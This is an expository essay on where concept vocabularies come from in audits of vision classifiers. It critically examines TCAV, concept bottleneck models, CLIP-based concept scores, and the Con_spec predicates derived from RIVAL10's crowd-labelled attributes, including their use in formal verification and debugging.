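# Expert-Elicited and Annotation-Derived Concepts for Specifying and Auditing Vision Models

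## What a concept list is and why an audit depends on it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "melanoma". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so nobody has written down the rule they use. Test accuracy measures how often the label is right but doesn't show what in the picture produced it, and a classifier can rely on the wrong features. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites skin-cancer detectors that rely on skin markings or band-aids instead of the lesion.

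Auditors try to examine a vision model before people depend on it. Many of them work with concepts, which are named properties that a person can recognise in an image, such as "metallic" or "has wheels". The list of concepts an audit uses is its concept vocabulary. Some vocabularies are expert-elicited, meaning that people trained in the domain chose or named the concepts, using their own knowledge or observations of the model's behaviour. Others are annotation-derived, meaning that the auditors took the concepts from a dataset whose images were already labelled with attributes. Either way, an audit can report only on the concepts in its vocabulary.

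### Why not pixels?

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog, bird, car and truck, and labels one photograph "truck". What would have to be true for that to be a good answer?

A requirement about wheels cannot be stated in terms of pixel positions and brightness values, which are all the network receives. Nobody has a formula over pixels that picks out wheels, because the wheel moves when the truck moves and almost all the pixel values of the same truck differ between noon and dusk. The lack of such a formula is much of the reason for training a network. Pixels do allow one useful kind of requirement, that a tiny change in their values should not change the label. But a classifier that labels every picture containing a grey road as a truck could meet that requirement perfectly.

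Concepts let us state the requirement in one line: if the output is "truck", wheels should score higher than ears. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) gives this example, and its specification language, Con_spec, builds on such comparisons. A testable statement that relates concepts to a model's output is called a property. An auditor who has scores for "wheels" and "ears" on each image can count how often the property fails and explain a failure to someone who doesn't know how neural networks work.

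This property is a fairly weak requirement, though. A network that recognises trucks by the road under them could still detect the wheels and the absence of ears, and so satisfy the property on every photograph. Because the vocabulary doesn't include "road", the audit would miss this reliance on the road and pass the model.

### Three choices and three ways to go wrong

The question of where an audit's concepts come from covers three separate decisions. Someone must choose the vocabulary, record which concepts are present in each image (the concept labels), and decide which properties a correct model should satisfy. Different people may make these decisions.

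Mangal and colleagues expect domain experts to supply the concepts and properties in practice, but in their case study they took both from the attribute labels of an existing dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, in a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, and radiologists also scored them on the X-rays. However, the model learned the relation between the concepts and the grade from data. The vocabulary is therefore correctly called "expert", but it remains open whether any expert would endorse how the model combines the concepts.

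Each decision can fail in its own way.

Coverage is the extent to which the vocabulary includes the concepts the model uses. The missing "road" is a failure of coverage. Such a failure can go unnoticed because every number in the audit may still be accurate.

Label validity is how closely concept labels, or scores learned from them, track the concept they name. If annotators tick "wheels" for every truck, even when the wheels are out of frame, a wheel score learned from those ticks is mostly a truck score. The property "trucks score high on wheels" then holds whatever the model does.

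Property validity is the extent to which a correct model should satisfy a stated property. For example, a property might require any image classified as "truck" to show wheels rather than ears. A truck photographed from above with a dog looking out of the window shows ears and no wheels, but "truck" is still the right answer, so a good model would violate the property.

Expertise in one of these matters does not carry over to the others. A doctor may know which signs define a disease without knowing that the network responds to the make of the camera.

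### How auditors read concepts out of a network

Each layer of a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed representing a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. For "striped", the auditor collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. The auditor can do this without retraining the network, even for concepts its makers never considered. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

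Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then uses the direction to question the model. A network gives each class a raw score, the logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. For each image $x$ of the class $k$ under study, TCAV computes whether that class's logit rises when the activations move a very small step along the CAV $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activations and $h_k$ is the rest of the network up to the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. If moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 80 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.8. A score of 0.5 is neutral. Because any two sets of images yield some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

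They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to check whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people shown heatmaps of important pixels identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, which is about chance.

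Later work found several problems with the method. The score counts only the sign of $S(x)$, so a tiny change in the logit counts as much as a large one. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces the score's instability to this hard cut-off and replaces it with a smooth function. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different random pictures give different scores for the same model and concept, and *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of labelled dataset also matters a great deal. Results can differ between layers too. Using a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, although the CAVs detected shapes with over 93%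 accuracy in every layer.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether CAVs represent the concepts they are named after. They trained a CAV for "horse", collected pictures without horses that it wrongly flagged as horses, and used only those pictures as positive examples for a second CAV, so that its training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, CAVs trained this way still detected the named concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. The horse CAVs presumably rely heavily on surroundings such as fields and fences. Researchers usually treat high accuracy as evidence that a CAV is sound, but these results show that it is poor evidence that the CAV represents the concept in its label.

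A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, builds the vocabulary into the classifier. One part of the network predicts concept scores from the image, and another part predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can therefore overwrite a score ("there is no bone spur here") and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues found that the constraint did little harm to accuracy. Their best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network on the knee X-rays (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale) and a somewhat larger error on a task with 200 bird species (19.9% against 17.5%).

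When a concept vocabulary lacks something the task needs, training may push the missing information into the scores of the listed concepts, an effect known as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that incomplete vocabularies are normal in real annotated datasets and that useful models have to allow some leakage. That may well be right for accuracy, but it also means that the score an auditor reads as "bone spur" partly reflects something else.

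CBMs also need concept labels for their training images, which Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, count among their main limitations. CLIP offers a way round this. It is a model trained on pictures paired with text, and it places both in one space, so that a picture lies near a text that fits it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it and used the names of classes as a ready-made classifier. Concepts work the same way. The auditor writes several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", averages their text vectors into one vector $t$, and scores the image vector $z$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

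$$\text{score} = \frac{z \cdot t}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

CLIP labels the images, so no one has to label them by hand, but the validity of the labels then depends on what CLIP has learned to associate with the concept word. The score also describes how CLIP represents the image, so to audit a different classifier, Mangal and colleagues first had to fit a mapping from that classifier's internal space to CLIP's.

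A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered to see which change affects the classifier's output. Ideally only one concept changes, as Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) require in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. An auditor can also start from any alteration that flips the output and ask people to name what changed. Dermatologists did this naming in an audit of melanoma classifiers.

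### An early comparison with doctors

The TCAV study includes one of the first attempts to compare a network with clinicians' own concepts. The network predicts the grade of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) on photographs of the back of the eye. They look for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and different signs are typical of different grades. Kim and colleagues used these signs as their concepts, based the expected relations between signs and grades on how doctors grade, and computed TCAV scores for the network.

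At grade 4, the network's scores matched the doctors' judgment. Signs relevant to that grade scored high, and a sign irrelevant to diagnosing it scored low. At grade 1, the scores matched less closely. Microaneurysms correctly scored high, but so did a category labelled HMA, which is more common at grade 2. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

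This is a good example of how a concept audit can help. A score that departs from medical practice suggests a possible reason for a known error, which a doctor can then discuss. The evidence is still thin, because only one doctor commented and the researchers did not test whether reducing the network's sensitivity to HMA removed the errors. The two kinds of aneurysm are also closely related, so the direction for one may partly capture the other.

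Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, returned to the question with public datasets and six signs from the clinical criteria. They built the CAVs more carefully, balancing the other signs between the images with and without each sign. This time microaneurysms came out as the most important sign at grade 1, where the criteria allow no other abnormality. At grade 2, the top-scoring sign was unexpectedly IRMA, a kind of abnormal small vessel that the criteria mainly associate with grade 3. An auditor checking the property "IRMA should not matter at grade 2" would have reported a fault. But Storås and Sundgaard found that several grade 2 images in the data did contain IRMA, so the network's behaviour was reasonable and the property was doubtful.

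In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered parts of retinal images and measured how the concept scores changed. They compared scores from a model that outlines structures in medical images with scores from a vision-language model. The outlining model located concepts better, but the vision-language model's scores for blood vessels were more faithful. Mollapour and colleagues conclude that a readable concept explanation needs its own audit.

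### What a missing concept does to the numbers

All of these comparisons begin with a list, and a gap in the list does more harm than leaving a blank. A small calculation shows why. Let a classifier's logit for "truck" depend on two concepts:

$$\text{logit} = 2a + 3b$$

Say that $a$ is how strongly wheels appear and $b$ how strongly a road appears. Both are standardised, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they have a correlation of 0.5, since pictures with wheels tend to have roads. An auditor has only "wheels" on the list and estimates its weight by fitting a straight line to the logit. Among pictures with a given value of $a$, the fitted value of $b$ is $0.5a$. The line therefore has a slope of

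$$2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3.5$$

The true weight is 2, but the auditor's estimate is 3.5 because it credits half of the road's influence to the wheels. The auditor would report that wheels matter a lot, and readers could not tell from that figure that the road had any influence. More pictures would not correct the error, since they would only make the estimate of 3.5 more precise.

How bad this gets depends on the correlation. The last column below gives the share of the logit's variance that the fitted line leaves unexplained.

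| Correlation of $a$ and $b$ | Estimated weight of $a$ (true value 2) | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 7% |

If the listed concept is negatively correlated with the unlisted one, it looks almost irrelevant. If the two are uncorrelated, the listed concept's weight is right, but the report still omits the larger influence. A strong positive correlation is the worst case, because the weight is furthest off when the fitted line seems to explain nearly everything.

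A concept that the model ignores can be given a weight in the same way. If the logit were $3b$ alone, the audit would still give wheels a weight of 1.5. Goyal and colleagues showed this by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its classification, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. Recolouring is the better test because it holds the bar's orientation fixed. In the truck example, an edit that changed only the wheels would recover their true weight of 2, but it would not reveal the effect of the road, since nobody thought of editing that.

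Rane and colleagues offer the most direct remedy so far. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations jointly among all the listed concepts and the class label, and reports the share that none of them explains. They tested it on a skin-cancer network trained on images without a certain artificial microscope mark. In the audit images, the mark's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which only checks whether a concept is readable from a layer, gave the mark up to 12% of the total importance, and CAVs also flagged it. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers.

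The unexplained share improves on scoring concepts one at a time, which cannot show that a list is inadequate. A large share warns that a concept may be missing but does not identify it. As Rane and colleagues note, a large share can also mean that the layer encodes a listed concept too nonlinearly for a linear method to capture. A small share does not prove that the list is complete, as the bottom row of the table shows.

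In a CBM, the gap can show up as lost accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats poor class prediction from the concepts, even with a very flexible final stage, as a general sign that the vocabulary is incomplete. In a medical example from Storås and Sundgaard, a CBM with six retinal signs reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the grades) of 56.0% on one test set, and a version without the two signs typical of severe disease reached 51.7%. The comparison is not clean, because the six-sign model had trained only on images from the same source as that test set. On a more varied test set, it did worse than the four-sign model, at 39.9% against 44.8%.

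Synthetic data avoids that problem, since the experimenters know what they left out. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a drawn-robot classification task whose concept list omitted foot shape. Three of the CBM variants tested passed extra image information to the final stage, so in principle they could have recovered foot shape on their own. Even with every listed concept corrected by hand, none of the three beat an ordinary network.

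## RIVAL10: deriving testable properties from crowd-labelled attributes

The makers of a synthetic dataset know every feature that separates its classes, but nobody knows this for photographs. An auditor working with photographs therefore has to find a list of concepts elsewhere, and the easiest source is a dataset that other people have already labelled. Mangal and colleagues used one such dataset, RIVAL10, to try out their specification language, Con_spec. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had built RIVAL10 for *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, which measures how much image classifiers depend on the object in a picture and how much on its background.

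### Who labelled what

RIVAL10 contains about 26,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They fall into ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each class combines two of ImageNet's narrower categories; "truck", for example, covers moving vans and semi-trailer trucks. Every photograph has a yes-or-no label for each of 18 attributes. Eleven are things an object can have: wheels, wings, text, a tail, a mane, horns, a beak, a long snout, ears, floppy ears and coloured eyes. The other seven describe the object as a whole: long, tall, rectangular, metallic, patterned, hairy and wet.

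Moayeri and colleagues, who are computer scientists, chose the attributes themselves, some of them inspired by earlier work. They wanted attributes that were "intuitively informative", meaning that a person might mention them when telling the classes apart. A linear classifier given only the labels for the 18 attributes predicts the correct class 93.3% of the time. The attributes are therefore well chosen by that standard, although a network trained on pixels may separate the classes in some other way.

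Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the images. Of the 218 people who took a qualifying test, 90 reached the required score and 39 did the labelling, at $1.50 for every 20 images. To monitor their work, the researchers included images that computer science graduate students had already labelled. On average, about 81% of the attributes the workers marked on these images were also in the students' labels (precision), and the workers found about 84% of the attributes the students had marked (recall). In a second round, workers outlined each marked attribute in the image, which gave a chance to remove false marks. This round covered only marked attributes, so any that the first worker had missed stayed missing.

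The instructions to the workers matter as much as the error rates. Workers were to mark only what they could see in the photograph, even if they knew the object had other attributes, and to leave out the background. "Long" and "tall" meant significantly longer or taller than a human, "wet" meant moist or in water, and "coloured eyes" meant eyes that are not black or brown. These rules are sensible for describing photographs, but they have odd effects when the descriptions are used as requirements.

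Researchers still rely on the labels. *SL-CBM* (2026), for example, used RIVAL10's attributes as the ground truth for judging concept bottleneck models.

### From percentages to 522 predicates

Con_spec has two basic statements. One is that the classifier assigns an image to a certain class. The other is that one concept is stronger than another in the image, for example wheels > ears, and Mangal and colleagues call this a strength predicate. An auditor joins such statements with "not", "and" and "or", so the requirement on trucks becomes:

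$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

The language leaves open where the concepts and predicates come from. For their case study, Mangal and colleagues treated a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's training images carried the corresponding attribute, and as irrelevant otherwise. They then required every relevant concept to outscore every irrelevant one.

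A class with $k$ relevant concepts therefore gets $k(18-k)$ predicates. Truck has six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, so it gets 6 × 12 = 72 predicates. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, lists the relevant concepts for all ten classes. The table shows these concepts and the ImageNet categories that make up each class.

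| Class | ImageNet categories | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | moving van, semi | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Car | station wagon, convertible | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | airliner, military plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Ship | ocean liner, container vessel | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
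| Cat | Persian cat, Egyptian cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | Labrador, golden retriever | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Equine | sorrel horse, zebra | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
| Deer | gazelle, impala | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | tailed frog, tree frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | goldfinch, house finch | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |
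| All | | | 522 |

The rule is quick and repeatable, and anyone with the labels can apply it. But it requires a correct model to find whatever is common in a set of photographs, and some of the results are strange.

"Tail" is not among the relevant concepts for cats, for example, so the rule requires ears > tail, and even hairy > tail, for every image that the network classifies as a cat. Many of the photographs presumably show a face or a curled-up cat, and the workers were following instructions when they left the tail unmarked. The requirement reflects how people photograph cats, not cat anatomy. If a cat is walking away from the camera with its tail up, a network that responds more to the tail than to the ears violates the property without being faulty.

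Other classes have similar problems. The "deer" are gazelles and impalas, which are antelopes, which is why horns are relevant to them. True deer grow antlers, and in most species only the males do, so a zoologist would hardly accept horns > tail as a requirement for deer. "Patterned" suits finches but not crows. Cars are longer than people, so by the workers' instructions "long" should apply to most cars. But too few car photographs were labelled "long", so the rule requires wheels > long.

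The properties also depend heavily on the 70% threshold. "Text" is relevant to trucks, probably because moving vans and semis often carry a company's name. Had the share of trucks with text fallen just short of 70%, the 12 predicates that require text to rank above another concept would have disappeared, and five new ones would have required wheels, metallic and the other relevant concepts to rank above text. Missed labels can also push a concept below the threshold. With a recall of 0.84, a concept visible in 80% of a class's photographs is marked in only about 67% of them, so the rule counts it as irrelevant.

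A more basic problem is that a property applies to every image, but the rule lets a relevant concept be absent from almost 30% of a class's images and an irrelevant one be present in up to 70%. Even perfect concept scores, which are always higher for a concept that is in the picture than for one that isn't, would violate the predicate whenever an image shows the irrelevant concept and lacks the relevant one. This could happen in almost 30% of the class's images. Mangal and colleagues assume that the predicates for a class would always hold with an ideal way of scoring concepts. That assumption is reasonable for predicates that someone has thought through, but it fails for predicates derived in this way.

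They would probably not object much to these examples, because they present the 522 predicates only as candidates, which experts would in practice replace with their own concepts and predicates. This is a fair reply to the complaint about cats' tails. A vehicle engineer would keep wheels > ears and might well drop text > tail. It is less clear what an expert would do with a predicate like hairy > tail, since nothing in zoology determines whether a cat is more hairy than it is tailed. No expert took part in the case study, so it gives no evidence about how well people can write specifications in this form.

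### How a network without language gets a score for "wheels"

The network under test was ResNet18, a small classifier with a 2016 design, which classified 96.73% of the test images correctly. Its encoder turns an image into a list $w$ of 512 activations, and its head, a single linear layer, turns these into ten class scores. The network has no component that links these activations to the word "wheels".

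CLIP does connect images to words, so the researchers built a bridge between the two models. The idea comes from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, who found that a linear layer is often enough to translate one model's image representation into CLIP's. For ResNet18 the translation is

$$z = Mw + d$$

where training chooses the matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ so that $z$ comes as close as possible to the vector CLIP itself gives the same image. On test images the map reproduced 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. Con_spec then scores concepts in the usual CLIP way, with $z$ as the image vector.

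Such a score depends on ResNet18's encoder, the map and how CLIP encodes the captions. Most of the caption templates are written for nouns, but seven of the 18 concepts are adjectives. For "tall", the templates produce phrases such as "a photo of many tall", and only six of them add the word "object". Averaging over the templates may reduce the problem, but this is not an ideal way to test for height.

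Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 misclassified as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but when they gave its classifier ResNet18's translated activations, the output was "ship". They offer this as evidence that the two spaces do not line up faithfully. For an audit, this mismatch is useful, because the concept scores are informative about ResNet18 only where its mistakes survive the translation. If the map were exact, so that the translated vector always equalled CLIP's own, the scores would be the same for every network.

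### Using the same predicates twice

Before using the concept scores, Mangal and colleagues checked their quality by measuring how often each class's test images satisfied its predicates. They reasoned that consistently low rates would point to poor scores. For trucks, the rates were high for nearly every predicate except those with "text". Results were similar for cars and other classes, and for scores taken directly from CLIP. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the scores were high quality.

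They then used the same predicates to specify the network's behavior. So if an image of a truck fails metallic > tail, the fault could lie in at least four places, namely the encoder, the map, CLIP's vector for one of the words, or the predicate itself. A failure is treated as evidence against the scores at the validation stage and against the network at the verification stage. The procedure can't distinguish these cases because it includes no independent check of the scores between the two stages.

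A high rate is also hard to interpret. If CLIP detected only an image's class, its "wheels" score would measure whether the image shows a truck, and the truck predicates about wheels would still pass this validation.

Before formal checking, the researchers also kept only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images, since these were more likely to be meaningful. In their check of CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 predicates for truck and 32 of the 45 for car. The 12 predicates that require text to rank higher can account for only about a third of the 35 that truck lost, so quite a few of the "consistently high" rates must have been 95% or lower.

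The filter is a sensible way to remove silly predicates, like the ones about cats' tails, but it also removes predicates that would reveal a common fault. If a network failed to register wheels on one truck in ten, and the scores reflected this, wheels > ears could fall below 95% and drop out of the specification. Only properties that the data already support go on to the formal check, so it can find rare violations but not frequent ones.

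### What CLIP's scores respond to

RIVAL10 would allow a better test, since it has labels for each image. One could compare the "wheels" scores of trucks whose wheels are visible with those of trucks whose wheels are hidden. Mangal and colleagues' validation needs no such labels once the predicates are given, which they present as an advantage, but the labels were available here.

*Text2Concept* compared text-derived concept scores for a larger network, ResNet-50, with RIVAL10's attribute labels and reported an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For 72% of the attributes, it was at least 0.75. These results are respectable, but they pool images from all ten classes, which makes it much easier for a scorer that recognises only classes to do well.

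To see how kind, take an attribute that is visible in 75% of the images in two classes and in none of the other eight. Let a scorer give every image in those two classes the same high score and every other image a low one. If each class has one unit of images, there are 8.5 units without the attribute: 8 from the other classes, and 0.5 from the two classes themselves. An image with the attribute beats the 8 units and ties with the 0.5, and a tie counts half, so the AUROC is

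$$\frac{8 + 0.25}{8.5} \approx 0.97$$

This scorer cannot tell a truck with visible wheels from one without, and it still does much better than 0.8.

The AUROC also does not test the comparison that Con_spec depends on. It measures how well one concept ranks different images, whereas a strength predicate compares two concepts in the same image. If CLIP's vector for "tail" were closer to images in general than its vector for "metallic", "tail" would be rated stronger too often, even if each concept ranked the images perfectly.

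In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) used three other datasets to run the kind of test that RIVAL10 would have allowed. They picked a class and a part that usually goes with it, then compared CLIP's average score for the part across three groups: images of the class that show the part, images of the class that don't, and images of a class that never has the part.

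| Dataset | Class with part, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Class without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The scores drop clearly when the class changes but hardly move when the part is missing. Images without the part had the higher average score in 40 to 50% of the comparisons. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies heavily on associations with the class. They didn't test RIVAL10's attributes, some of which, such as "metallic", describe a whole object and may be easier for CLIP. But for parts like wheels, ears and tails, this is the best evidence available, and it suggests that CLIP is uncomfortably close to the imaginary class-only scorer.

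Two other studies are consistent with this. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that the class name in a caption affects CLIP's score far more than the details do. Adding an absurd detail, as in "a bird with blue wheels", made little difference on average. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) examined which parts of a computer-drawn scene drive CLIP's match with a caption, and found CLIP best at colour and worst at size and location. "Tall" and "long" are judgments of size, and 24 of the 72 truck predicates state that one of them is stronger than another attribute.

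Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) raise the latest objection in *Attack logics, not outputs*, where they look for small image changes that make a network break a concept-based property. They argue that Con_spec's use of CLIP brings in the ambiguity of language, and they expect it to be imprecise for terms with small visual differences, such as a circle and an octagon. They add that Con_spec reads concepts from a single layer, although simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers and fade later. They didn't measure any of these effects. In RIVAL10, for example, "tail" could mean part of an animal or part of an aircraft, and might even suggest a lorry's tail lights. "Ears" and "floppy ears", which look similar, are also separate concepts, and for a cat the first must outscore the second.

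How much this matters depends on the property. CLIP will usually score wheels above ears for a truck, if only because it recognises trucks. A specification that has to separate an octagonal sign from a round one needs scores that depend on the shape itself. Dankworth and colleagues train a small detector for each concept on labelled examples, which avoids the ambiguity of words but requires the labelling that CLIP was supposed to make unnecessary.

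### Proof inside a box

A count over test images covers only those images, whereas formal verification aims to show that a property holds for every point in a region. With Con_spec, this takes little computation because verification works on the activations $w$ and does not require analyzing the encoder.

Both halves of a property are linear there. The head outputs "truck" when the truck score is at least as high as each of the nine other class scores, which gives nine linear inequalities in $w$. The concept comparison is linear as well, because the length of $z$ appears on both sides and cancels. To look for a counterexample to wheels > ears, a standard solver searches the region for activations that the head labels "truck" and that satisfy

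$$z \cdot q_{\text{ears}} > z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $q_{\text{ears}}$ and $q_{\text{wheels}}$ are the text vectors, scaled to length 1. If there is no solution even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the property holds throughout the region. If a solution exists, the solver maximizes $\varepsilon$, and the maximum is the violation measure. The solver takes at most a few seconds per property.

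The region is the difficult part, and a proof is practically impossible without one. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, nine inequalities can guarantee a tenth over the whole space only if the tenth's direction is a weighted sum of the other nine directions with no negative weights. Nine directions span a tiny part of a 512-dimensional space, and a concept direction from CLIP is extremely unlikely to lie in that part. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends heavily on how tightly the region encloses real images.

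Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds of box-shaped region. For truck, A1 is the smallest box around the activations of all images that the network classifies as trucks, so each of the 512 activations may range from its lowest value among those images to its highest. A2 is built the same way, but from only the images that the network correctly classifies as trucks. For A3, the researchers grouped the images by patterns of neuron activity and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for truck and 10 for car.

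The violations varied a lot between properties in the large boxes. For truck, rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation, and wheels > coloured eyes had a large one. The researchers took the large value to mean that the property is less likely to hold. But $\varepsilon$ measures the worst point in the box, not how common such points are. Every property in this check had already held on more than 95% of the training images.

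The worst point may not resemble any image. Suppose there were only two activations and two images, at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), combinations that neither image has. With 512 activations, nearly all of the box consists of such combinations. The solver also tends to return such points, because a linear quantity reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. Mangal and colleagues often found that violations came from noise in the region and not from the model, and they point out that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically.

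For both truck and car, A2 gave lower violations than A1 for every property. The correctly classified images are a subset of all the images with that output, so A2's box lies inside A1's, and its worst point can't be worse than that of A1's box. The researchers expected lower violations because they thought a model should satisfy more of its specification where its answers are correct, but this nesting would have produced them anyway. Nesting also explains most of the improvement in A3. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations, but each contained only one image.

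When the researchers checked CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every property, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average activations in each direction. The violations grew from about 0.3 in those boxes to about 6 at two standard deviations. The researchers conclude that proofs are possible even for large models, but that the properties hold only in small regions. I would add that no proof here covers a set as broad as "all trucks".

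### Debugging with the same predicates

Hu and colleagues used the predicates more practically, to find out why ResNet18 makes mistakes. They describe RIVAL10's labels as "annotations by domain experts", but the labels came from the 39 Mechanical Turk workers, and the 70% rule turned them into requirements like ears > tail. A reader who trusts the description will assume that these requirements rest on expert knowledge. Hu and colleagues warn that human-defined concepts may be incorrect, but they call these ones high-quality.

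They first located the faults. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly. For each of the 145, they translated ResNet18's activations into CLIP's space and applied CLIP's classifier. They attributed the error to the encoder if the resulting class was wrong and to the head if it was right, since in that case the activations evidently still held the necessary information. This gave 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors.

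To test the method, they randomised some of the network's weights. When they damaged the whole encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. Both results are convincing, but when they damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, the method attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors (72%) to the head. It seems to work for widespread damage but not for a fault in one place, which is what a developer would usually be looking for.

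The researchers then computed how often each of the 18 × 18 possible comparisons between concepts held for a group of images, and displayed the rates as a grid, which they call a semantic heatmap. On correctly classified trucks, most of the 72 relevant predicates had high rates, except metallic > tail and several predicates with "text". They concluded that the model has difficulty identifying text and distinguishing "metallic" from "tail", but CLIP's word vectors could equally explain the low rates.

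They then subtracted the grid for misclassified trucks from the grid for correct ones. For encoder errors, ten relevant predicates, mostly about wheels and text, differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and the researchers suggest that the model is faulty specifically on images with wheels or text. But there were only eight such trucks, so each image shifts a rate by 0.125 and these differences amount to two to four photographs. The average difference over the whole grid was also larger for encoder errors (0.115) than for head errors (0.077), which fits the idea that a faulty encoder distorts the concepts. But there were only 14 head errors, and chance variation alone would make the average for eight images about 1.3 times the average for 14, compared with the observed ratio of 1.5.

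Finally, they tried to catch mistakes as they happen by checking whether a new image's grid looks more like those of past errors or past successes. The paper's introduction reports about 80% accuracy in detecting both misclassifications and adversarial images, which are images altered very slightly to fool a network. The detailed results are weaker. On a mixture of adversarial attacks, the method caught 63% of the altered images and passed 85% of the clean ones. For ordinary misclassifications, the overall detection rate was 16.3%. The rates for the individual classes are all between 50% and 100%, so the overall figure can't be their average, and one of them must be wrong or measure something different. The class rates mean little anyway, because the held-out quarter of the errors is only about 40 images, or four per class. The method also wrongly flagged 92% of correctly classified horses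 and zebras.

Hu and colleagues also found that their version of CLIP kept only 14.8% accuracy when they changed the images' brightness. A monitor that depends on CLIP's space may therefore need well-lit pictures, which would seriously limit its use outdoors.

### What the 18 attributes leave out

RIVAL10's vocabulary has a known gap that better scores and better predicates would not close. Moayeri and colleagues added noise separately to the object and to the background and compared the loss of accuracy. Across several kinds of model, accuracy on ships often fell more when the noise was in the background than when it was on the ship. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the output highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

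None of the 522 predicates can express this. Workers were told to ignore the background, so there are no labels for water, coast or branch. The nearest concept is "wet", which workers could mark for a ship because it is in water. The rule makes "wet" relevant to ships, so a network that recognises ships by the sea around them would score well on wet > wheels, and this would count in its favour under the specification.

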